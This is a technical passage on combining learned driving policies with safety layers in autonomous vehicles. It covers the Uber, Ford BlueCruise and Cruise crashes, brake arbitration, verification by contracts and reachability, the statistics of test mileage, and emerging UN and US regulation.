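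Besides the delay, Uber capped the rate at which braking could increase at 5 m/s³, so the car needed well over a second to reach its maximum permitted braking of 7 m/s². A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that if the car had started braking when the software recognised the emergency, the impact would still have been at about 30 mph under this cap, and at a little over 20 mph under the 20 m/s³ cap that Uber adopted after the crash. Removing the delay alone would therefore have achieved much less than removing both restrictions.

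The Volvo had its own automatic emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The Los Angeles Times (2018) reported the investigators' early explanation that emergency braking was off under computer control "to reduce the potential for erratic vehicle behavior". The NTSB's final report gives two more specific reasons for disabling Volvo's system. The two sets of radar used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals, and Volvo had not designed the brake module to prioritize one command if both systems told it to brake.

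Volvo later simulated the crash with its system switched on, using 20 variations of the woman's movement. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Slowing down gave her time to get clear, so the car did not need to stop to avoid her. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, so the real system might have done worse.

Uber overcame both obstacles by moving its radars to another frequency and working with Volvo on a priority rule that depends on the circumstances. It also shortened the delay in stages before removing it, and allowed hard braking even when a crash was unavoidable. Uber reported no increase in false alarms, but it was then testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop, compared with up to 45 mph before the crash. That result is weak evidence about false alarms at higher speeds, where the software has to judge objects further away.

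### Phantom braking and Ford's hands-free system

Drivers call needless automatic braking "phantom braking". Ford's BlueCruise, a hands-free system that requires the driver to keep watching the road, shows the risk of guarding against it in both the driving system and the safety layer. In early 2024, two Mustang Mach-E cars using BlueCruise hit stationary cars on motorways at night, killing three people. One was travelling at about 75 mph in San Antonio and the other at about 72 mph in Philadelphia.

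According to the NTSB, the adaptive cruise control that sets BlueCruise's speed does not respond to stationary vehicles when the car exceeds 65 mph. Ford designed it this way because the sensors can misidentify signs and bridges as stopped cars, and sudden braking would endanger the traffic behind. Above that speed, avoiding a stopped car depends on the driver and the emergency braking.

The emergency braking had a similar limitation because it acts only when the combined camera and radar data give high confidence in a hazard. In Philadelphia, the system detected the stationary car 0.4 seconds before impact, probably from radar alone, and did not request braking. Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect current systems of this type to be confident enough to brake for a stationary vehicle at night and at such speeds. The cruise control and the emergency brake could therefore both fail to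 respond to the same hazard, partly because Ford had designed both to avoid false alarms.

Drivers can also switch off the emergency braking and keep using BlueCruise, though in the San Antonio crash the braking was on and never activated. The NTSB found that both drivers should have had time to react, and that distraction helps explain why they didn't, along with alcohol and speeding in the Philadelphia crash. It recommended that Ford require emergency braking to be on whenever BlueCruise is running in new vehicles, and asked the US Department of Transportation for guidelines on running the two together.

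Braking too late to avoid a crash can still save lives. The NTSB calculated that a car travelling at 74 mph that started braking 146 feet from a stationary vehicle would hit it at about 39 mph. According to a study of US crash data cited by the NTSB, the risk of serious or fatal injury was about 76% at the higher speed and under 1% at the lower. This is a strong argument against Uber's old rule of withholding hard braking when it could not prevent the crash entirely.

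The coming US standard will require emergency braking systems to avoid hitting stationary vehicles at up to 62 mph and to activate at up to about 90 mph. Manufacturers will therefore have less freedom to prevent phantom braking by designing systems to ignore stopped cars, and will need perception that can distinguish a car from a bridge.

### Which braking command wins

When two systems can brake, the simplest arbitration rule is to follow the stronger command. The brake module in Uber's Volvo lacked any such rule. *Brake arbitration* (2025), a patent, describes an emergency braking system isolated from the main driving software. An arbiter receives its commands along with safe-stop requests from other monitoring systems, and in one version it selects the highest deceleration.

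Under this rule, no system can cancel another's braking, but false alarms add up. Three independent sources that each brake needlessly once every 28 hours will together do so about every nine hours. The rule also ignores steering, so it would apply full braking in the van example, even on the wet road where braking makes the swerve impossible.

The rule that lets human drivers cancel emergency braking by steering works because a driver who swerves has usually seen the hazard. A driving network steers all the time, so its steering isn't evidence that it has detected a hazard. If its steering could cancel the braking, a policy that steered around a bend towards a cyclist it had not detected might disable the car's last protection against a collision.

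A safer compromise is to let the policy cancel braking only when the emergency system's own sensors confirm that the planned path is clear. This makes the emergency system more complex, because it needs a wider view and a way to predict where the car will go. It can also require more certainty to release the brakes than to apply them.

### Cruise's second movement

A system can still fail after a successful intervention, when it decides what to do next. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car braked but struck her at 18.6 mph and ran over her. It stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact, with her underneath. It moved off again about a twentieth of a second later (Koopman, 2024, *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*) and dragged her roughly 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

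The second movement was itself a safety manoeuvre, meant to get the car out of traffic after a collision. The engineering firm Exponent traced the cause in an analysis that Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator. The car's software had lost accurate track of the pedestrian and misclassified the collision as a side impact. After a side impact, the car was programmed to stop in the outermost lane instead of making an emergency stop on the spot. It was already in the outermost lane, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software did not accept its position and the car drove on.

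Another check ended the manoeuvre. The pedestrian's body was resisting the car's motion, and the sensors recorded one wheel turning differently from the others. The software never detected that someone was underneath, but it treated the wheel reading as a fault and stopped the car. Koopman notes that the car might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet.

By the tests for coherence, the emergency braking left the car in a state from which no automatic manoeuvre was safe, but the software started one anyway. Such manoeuvres are meant to reach what the industry calls a "minimal risk condition". Koopman objects that the term means only a stable stop, which may not be the least risky option. Here the car was already in a stable stop when the manoeuvre began.

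Koopman argues that the car should at least have needed permission from Cruise's remote operators before moving again. The operators connected within five seconds of the impact, but the car was already pulling over by then, so even a short mandatory wait might have let them intervene. Cruise chose a similar remedy when it recalled all 950 of its cars. Krisher (2023) reported for the Associated Press that the new software would keep the cars stationary in similar cases.

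Staying put also causes problems. Before the crash, Cruise's cars had caused friction with the city by blocking traffic and getting in the way of emergency crews. A car that stayed put after every minor bump would add to that friction, so the rule has to distinguish a scraped bumper from a person under the wheels. When the software can't determine which has happened, waiting unnecessarily for a human is much safer than moving with someone under the car.

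### Repeated switching

Control can also pass back and forth many times in a few seconds. Suppose a car is approaching a stationary queue at 15 m/s, and the policy has failed to detect the queue and keeps proposing to hold the current speed. The layer assumes braking of 6 m/s² when it calculates whether the car can still stop, but it brakes at 8 m/s². Ignoring delay, each 0.1 s cycle of braking at first adds about 0.5 m of spare stopping room, and each cycle without braking uses up 1.5 m. The layer therefore brakes for three cycles, releases the brakes for one because the car can safely hold its speed for that long, and starts again. The car stops in less than three seconds, after the brakes have come on nine times.

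Every step in this sequence is safe, and the theorem does not rule it out. But passengers would find it alarming, and the driver behind would see the brake lights flicker.

The usual fix is hysteresis, which uses one threshold to start an intervention and a more demanding one to end it. If the layer starts braking when the spare room reaches zero but releases only when it has grown to 3 m, the car slows to about 9 m/s before the policy gets control back. The policy uses up the 3 m in about a third of a second, the layer brakes again, and this time the car stops, so the brakes come on twice instead of nine times. This doesn't reduce the stopping margin as long as designers change only the release threshold. However, the car brakes for longer than necessary, which delays it and raises the risk of a collision from behind.

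A minimum dwell time makes each controller keep control for a set period. Applied to the fallback, it prevents rapid switching but magnifies false alarms. At 15 m/s, a false alarm that brakes the car for a tenth of a second slows it by 0.8 m/s, whereas a dwell time of one second slows it by 8 m/s, more than half its speed. Applied to the policy, a dwell time is dangerous because the safety layer can't intervene until the period ends. At the same speed, the car travels 15 m unprotected in one second. Uber's action suppression had much the same effect, and the car travelled about 19 m before it ended. Even when only the fallback has a dwell time, a more urgent stop must be able to interrupt it, or the car would have to complete a mistaken pull-over like Cruise's.

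Neither remedy changes what the policy proposes, so the conflict can return as soon as the policy regains control. Planners that account for the safety layer's interventions in advance, such as SHARP, address the cause.

Gradual blending, which can help in training, also smooths the handover. Cao and colleagues derive the smallest share λ that the safe controller needs if the chance of an unsafe action is to stay below a chosen limit:

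$$\lambda = \frac{\beta\sigma - \mu}{m_{\text{safe}} - \mu + \beta\sigma}$$

Here μ is the average safety margin of the policy's proposals, σ is how much that margin varies, and $m_{\text{safe}}$ is the margin of the safe controller's action. β rises as the chosen limit gets stricter. If the result is negative, the policy keeps full control.

Suppose μ and σ are both 1 and $m_{\text{safe}}$ is 4. With β = 2, the safe controller gets a 20% share. If the variation follows a bell curve, about 2.3% of the blended actions are still unsafe, or one every four or five seconds at ten actions a second. Reducing that to one action in a million requires a β of about 4.75, which raises the safe controller's share to 48%. The car then drives much more cautiously than the policy proposes, even though most of the policy's proposals were safe.

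Blending therefore makes safety probable rather than guaranteed. The formula also assumes that the margin changes evenly between the two actions, which is false in the earlier case of controllers that swerve in opposite directions. Cao and colleagues also allow for a hard check on the action, so the system can still switch abruptly when blending fails.

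## Whether the combined system can be verified

Engineers can prove the safety layer correct, drive the policy for a million miles, and still know little about how the two behave together. The proof assumes that the layer's inputs are correct, and the million miles include few of the moments that follow an intervention. Engineers can prove some of what is missing about the combined system, but they have to test the rest.

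### Reasoning by contracts

A contract states what a component assumes about its surroundings and what it guarantees in return. Engineers check each component against its own contract, then check that the guarantees of some components cover the assumptions of others. Here is an invented set of contracts for stopping behind stationary obstacles:

| Component | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacle detector | Clear weather | Reports every obstacle by the time it is 40 m away |
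| Brakes | Dry road | Slow the car at 6 m/s² after a delay of at most 0.3 s |
| Monitor | Both guarantees above, and a speed of at most 20 m/s | Calls for braking while the car can still stop |

A car travelling at 20 m/s needs 39.3 m to stop, so the components' contracts together imply that it stops in time. Nobody has to test every combination of detector, brakes and monitor. The conclusion holds only in clear weather, on dry roads and at speeds up to 20 m/s, because the contracts assume these conditions and no component guarantees them.

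*ScenicProver* (2025) presents a framework for verifying systems with learned components, and its definition allows for a detector that sometimes fails. A contract is a pair of conditions, an assumption $\mathcal{A}$ and a guarantee $\mathcal{G}$, and a drive satisfies it if

$$\mathcal{A} \Rightarrow \mathcal{G}$$

The contract requires that if the assumption holds throughout the drive, the guarantee does too. The framework then deals with the probability that a drive satisfies the contract.

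Engineers can bound the risk for the whole car by adding up the risks for its parts. If the detector's contract fails in one drive in 1,000, and the other two contracts each fail in one in 100,000, then a contract fails in at most 1.02 drives per 1,000. This bound holds even if the failures tend to coincide, but it is never lower than the detector's own failure rate. To claim a lower risk, a developer needs a second detector and evidence that the two rarely fail together.

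Under this definition, a drive in which the assumption fails also counts as satisfying the contract. If the detector misses the obstacle in 30 of 100 test drives, the monitor's contract holds in all 30, even if the car crashes every time. A high score for the monitor therefore means little unless the developer also reports how often its assumptions held.

### Computing everywhere other road users could go

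When the obstacle is another moving vehicle, the contracts also need an assumption about how that vehicle might move. Reachability analysis computes the set of positions the vehicle could reach under that assumption. Suppose the car ahead is travelling at 15 m/s and can brake at up to 8 m/s² or accelerate at up to 3 m/s². After one second it will have moved between 11 and 16.5 m, a range of 5.5 m. After two seconds it will have moved between 14 and 36 m, a range of about 22 m.

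Krasowski, Wang and Althoff, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Lane Changing Using Set-Based Prediction*, applied this to a learned policy that decides when to change lanes. Their safety layer works in four steps:

1. It computes the areas that nearby vehicles could occupy, given their physical limits and traffic rules such as the ban on reversing on a highway.
2. It plans a trajectory for each action open to the car and adds hard braking at the end.
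3. It rejects any action whose trajectory overlaps one of those areas at any time, or that ends in a state from which the car might be unable to stay safe.
4. The policy chooses from what remains. If nothing remains, a cruise control with its own safety proof takes over.

The car never carries out the added braking, which serves only to check that it would still have a way out.

The proof holds only if the assumed physical limits are correct. If the car ahead brakes at 9 m/s² when the assumed maximum is 8, it moves only 10.5 m in the first second, which is outside the computed range. Wider limits prevent this error but leave less free road, the same tradeoff as with the braking values in RSS. Krasowski and colleagues found that their car drove more cautiously than human drivers in dense traffic for this reason. They suggest comparing recorded motion with the computed sets, which can reveal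 limits that are too tight but cannot prove that no driver will ever brake harder.

### Where the proofs stop

Like the all-time safety theorem, reachability analysis depends on what the car has perceived, so it computes no reachable set for a motorcyclist the sensors miss.

Errors about the car itself can also invalidate the proof, and they can do so without warning. When Borquez and Fisac made their racing track slippery, they cut the friction coefficient from 1.05 to 0.6, which lengthens a car's shortest stopping distance by 75%. The filter was then computing safety margins that the car no longer had. They point out that a deployed system generally can't detect when its assumptions have stopped holding.

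Progress is harder to prove than safety. The safety proof holds even if other drivers do the worst thing within their limits. But if the car is waiting to pass a parked van, the worst case is oncoming traffic that never leaves a gap, and then no safe policy gets past. A proof of progress therefore needs a more favorable assumption, such as a gap of eight seconds at least once a minute. Engineers have to base that assumption on measurements of how people usually drive on that road.

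### What retraining reopens

Suppose the obstacle detector in the earlier contracts is part of the policy, as it might be in a joined design. A retrained version finds more obstacles overall, but in the worst case it now does not report one until the car is 36 m away. The car still needs 39.3 m to stop from 20 m/s, so it hits the obstacle at about 6 m/s (23 km/h). The monitor has not changed and its proof is still correct, but one of the proof's assumptions is now false.

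The engineers could restore the guarantee by lowering the speed limit to 19 m/s, but they would have to notice the change, and they could miss it if they looked only at average accuracy, which would improve. They need to test every new version's worst-case detection distance, which for a large network is a statistical estimate. Freezing the detector while the rest of the policy learns would avoid the problem, but it would lose some of the improvement that shared training is supposed to bring.

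Some shared information can change without invalidating the proof. In Borquez and Fisac's filter, even if retraining made the confidence scores completely wrong, the guarantee would still hold inside the operational design domain, because every strictness setting satisfies the theorem. The developers would only have to repeat their driving tests. Developers can therefore check, for each shared signal, whether the proof requires it to be correct. The monitor needs a correct list of obstacles, for example, but the planned path can be bad because the monitor is there to check it.

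Krasowski and colleagues provide some evidence that swapping policies works when the safety layer needs nothing from the policy. When they added the layer to policies trained without it, the policies caused no collisions and reached their goals in 87% of scenes, as often as the best policy trained with the layer. But the layer used exact positions from recorded traffic, so the test didn't include the perception errors that a new version might bring.

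### Testing what follows an intervention

Testing the policy and the layer separately misses many of the situations that arise when they run together. For example, the layer may brake hard halfway through a lane change and leave the car stopped at an angle across two lanes. Recordings of ordinary driving contain few such cases, and a test of the layer may end once the car has stopped, but the policy has to drive on from there with a queue forming behind it.

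Replaying recorded traffic doesn't solve this problem. Thirumalai of Waymo compares it to stepping into a video in which the other cars move but ignore what you do. If the safety layer brakes for no reason, the recorded car behind doesn't react and hits the simulated car. Krasowski and colleagues sensibly excluded such crashes from their results, because a real driver would probably have reacted. But this also means that a layer isn't penalized for braking that would have caused a real collision from behind.

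A closed-loop simulation lets the other cars react, so engineers can follow the car through the intervention, the handover and the next minute of driving. The results depend on how realistically the simulated drivers behave, including in situations real drivers seldom experience, such as a car stopping in front of them for no visible reason. Waymo runs tens of billions of miles in simulation and uses an AI "critic" to find bad driving in both simulated and real miles. People could not review nearly that much driving, but the critic may share the driving system's blind spots if both learned from the same data.

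Fault injection adds rare events that normal simulation might never produce. Engineers break something on purpose and observe how the whole car responds. They might delete a cyclist from the list of objects, freeze a camera image, delay a message by 0.2 s or lower the tyre grip, as Borquez and Fisac did. They can also make the safety layer brake on an empty road. It takes little effort to produce thousands of these interventions at awkward moments and count how often the policy then drives on normally, stays stuck or triggers another intervention.

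The result of a fault-injection test can depend on where engineers insert the fault. Deleting a cyclist from the policy's object list favours a safety layer with its own detector, because the fault never reaches that detector. Adding fog to the raw lidar data could stop both the policy and the safety layer from detecting the cyclist. To compare separate and joined designs fairly, engineers need to insert each kind of fault in the proportion found on real roads, but developers don't know those proportions well.

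*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (European Commission, 2026) includes a modest physical test of this type for automated valet parking. The tester places an object in the car's path, and the car has to stop. The tester then removes the object, and the car has to continue, so a car that stops safely but never moves again would fail. Testers may also run several steps in a row without restarting the trip. The cars travel at no more than 30 km/h, so passing is little evidence of how they would behave on a motorway.

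### How many miles are enough

Road testing captures everything that simulation gets wrong, but deaths are so rare that it takes an enormous distance. If deaths occur at random at an average rate of *r* per mile, the chance of driving *n* miles without one is $e^{-rn}$. To rule out a rate of *r* or higher with 95% confidence, that chance must be no more than 5%:

$$e^{-rn} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n = \frac{\ln 20}{r} \approx \frac{3}{r}$$

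By the statistical rule of three, ruling out a rate above one death per 100 million miles, roughly the rate for US traffic as a whole, takes about 300 million miles without a death. If one death occurs along the way, the requirement rises to about 474 million miles.

Waymo had driven more than 200 million miles without a human driver by August 2026. Even if nobody had died in a crash during those miles, they would rule out only rates above 1.5 deaths per 100 million miles. Under the same assumption, Zoox's 3 million miles would rule out only rates above 100 deaths per 100 million miles, a hundred times the target.

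The calculation also assumes that the system stays the same. A fleet that drives 5 million miles a week would need 60 weeks without a software change to reach 300 million. If it updates its software every month, each version covers about 22 million miles, enough to rule out a death rate above one per 7 million miles. To count miles driven by earlier versions, a developer would have to show that the new version is similar enough to them, which is hard when the whole network has been retrained.

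A separate safety layer is an advantage for verification because it can stay the same while the policy changes, so its record can build up over many policy versions. But a new policy may lead the car into situations the layer has rarely faced, so miles driven with earlier policies are only partial evidence of how the layer will perform with the new one.

The same arithmetic applies to interventions. To rule out a handover failure rate above 1%, testers need 300 interventions in a row without a failed handover. If the car needs an intervention once every 10,000 hours, as in the earlier examples, that takes 3 million hours of driving, but a simulator can produce 300 interventions in an afternoon. In the racing study, the car finished all 60 slippery laps with the best filters, which by the same rule excludes only a crash rate above about 5% per lap.

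### What a single score can hide

The results from Krasowski and colleagues depend heavily on the choice of metric. The team tested two types of network on recorded highway scenes: an LSTM, which has a memory of earlier moments, and an MLP, which does not. One version of each type learned and drove with the safety layer, and another did so without it.

| | Collisions, no layer | Collisions, with layer | Reached goal, no layer | Reached goal, with layer |
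|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 1.3% | 0% | 95.0% | 87.5% |
| MLP | 0.8% | 0% | 97.1% | 75.4% |

Whether the layer improves a benchmark score can depend on how heavily the benchmark weights collisions, even when the driving results are the same. If the score is the percentage of goals reached minus a weight times the percentage of collisions, then with a weight of 1, both networks score better without the layer. With a weight of 10, the layer raises the LSTM's score from 82.0 to 87.5 but lowers the MLP's from 89.1 to 75.4. The layer improves both scores only if a collision counts as much as 28 missed goals.

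A weight of 28 is low for a fatal collision but may be high for a scraped bumper. A missed goal can be trivial here, since the scenes last about 12 seconds and a car may only have changed lanes too late. Combining the two numbers hides information that a buyer or regulator would want. Krasowski and colleagues conclude that the cars with the layer reached their goals about as reliably as the others, which is too favorable to the MLP.

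The layer stopped many cars from reaching their goals, but average speed does not show this either. It was almost identical for all four policies and the human drivers. A developer should therefore report collisions, delays, needless interventions and repeated interventions separately.

Regulators are also looking for warning signs that appear before anyone is hurt. GlobalAutoRegs, a site that catalogues UN documents on vehicle rules, summarises a European Commission study of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, following distance scored 0.883 at separating crashes from normal driving, and time to collision scored 0.832. Data on such measures accumulate much faster than data on deaths. But a safety layer controls following distance directly, so a layer that always keeps a long gap would score well on that measure while holding up traffic.

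### What standards and regulators ask for

Besides ISO 26262, three standards are relevant to how driving functions interact. ISO 21448 (2022) covers shortcomings other than malfunctions. It calls for developers to describe a function together with the other vehicle systems it depends on, and to search for conditions that trigger unsafe behaviour. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) extends this kind of work to AI components, including their training data. UL 4600 (first published in 2020) calls for a safety case for the entire autonomous vehicle, and requires developers who rely on redundancy to consider what could defeat both parts. None of the three prescribes either a separate or a joined design.

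UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) covers driver assistance systems, which steer and control speed while a driver supervises, and separate UN rules cover automated driving. Under Regulation 171, manufacturers must document how the system connects to other vehicle systems and assess both its individual features and the complete system in the vehicle. Because performance tests can't verify everything, the regulation also lets authorities check "shall be designed to" requirements by examining the design, for example by analysing the system's control strategy.

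The UN's vehicle-standards forum approved a regulation and a parallel technical regulation for self-driving cars in June 2026. Global Issues' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that manufacturers must have their safety management audited, prove that their simulation tools are credible and monitor their vehicles after release. The car must drive at least as well as a competent human. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that the manufacturer makes its case through claims, arguments and evidence, which an authority or a designated assessor reviews.

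Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. In a notice dated July 30, the United Nations (2026) gave countries six months to object, and the regulation counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of them do. The technical regulation is for countries under a different treaty, including the United States. Each of these countries then decides whether to bring it into national law, according to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026).

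According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative told the forum that these rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests. This approach suits a combined system, because no fixed list of tests could cover every interaction between a policy and its layer. It also relies heavily on the assessor, who has to judge whether an argument about shared perception is convincing. A British paper from September, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, points out that some of the regulation's requirements have no instructions for assessing them.

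Governments have started to discuss learned driving specifically. In October, Japan proposed that the UN group consider whether end-to-end systems need their own requirements, because their decisions are hard to inspect, reproduce and trace after an accident. The Netherlands proposed regulating AI through a company's processes for data, testing and changes, partly to avoid re-approving each model update. That would let developers release improvements quickly, but verification would then rely on the company's own checks. In the earlier example, those checks would have to catch a drop in detection distance from 40 m to 36 m.

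### The US emergency-braking rule

US law is set to require automatic emergency braking, a basic safety layer, in nearly every new car, whatever policy drives it. The standard, FMVSS No. 127, currently applies to major carmakers from September 1, 2029. On November 24, 2026, NHTSA proposed moving that date to September 1, 2031, in *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*. Small manufacturers would have until September 2032 instead of September 2030. Despite the title, the change is still a proposal, and the public has 60 days from its publication in the Federal Register to comment.

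NHTSA's reason is that the technology has improved less than the agency expected. In preliminary tests, 2025 models had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in poor light. The Ford cars that hit stationary vehicles were also travelling fast at night, so the technology is weak in conditions where drivers need the backup. NHTSA is also asking for data on false alarms and the dangers of unexpected braking, and it proposes a procedure to verify that a system can detect its own malfunction and alert the driver.

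The delay weakens one possible argument for relying on the learned policy alone, which is that cars will soon have a separate, legally required brake anyway. Brakes that meet the full standard may now be five years away. The standard also tests whether the car avoids vehicles and pedestrians ahead, but passing doesn't show how the brake would behave while a driving network was steering around the same obstacle.

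### What would settle the dispute

Comparing separate and joined designs by counting deaths would take too long. Suppose one design led to one death per 100 million miles and the other to half as many. To have an 80% chance of detecting even that large a difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 4.7 billion miles with each design, more than 20 times Waymo's driverless total.

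A faster experiment would put both layers in the same cars, behind the same policy. One layer would control the brakes while the other only recorded what it would have done. Engineers would examine the scenes where the two disagreed. If they disagreed in 20 dangerous scenes, one layer would have to be right in at least 15 for luck to be an unlikely explanation. Since the recording layer never acts, engineers would need closed-loop simulation to find out what would have happened if it had intervened.

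The developer would need to publish how many of the policy's missed hazards each layer caught, how often each braked needlessly, how often a second intervention followed the first, and how much time each added to a journey. It should then retrain the policy several times without changing either layer's code, and repeat the measurements.

If defenders of separation are right, the joined layer will miss many of the hazards that the policy misses, and its performance will shift with each retraining. If neither happened over several versions, and the joined layer also braked needlessly less often than a separate one, the case for full separation would be much weaker. Sharing perception would be hard to justify if the separate layer caught hazards that the joined one missed and delayed passengers by only a few seconds per trip. The answer may also differ by signal. For example, it may be safe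 to share the planned path but not the object list.

One such experiment would compare only two particular layers, and a poor separate layer could perform worse than a good joined one for reasons unrelated to separation, so several developers would have to run the experiment. NVIDIA could start with little new hardware because the car it developed with Mercedes-Benz already runs two sets of perception and planning software side by side.
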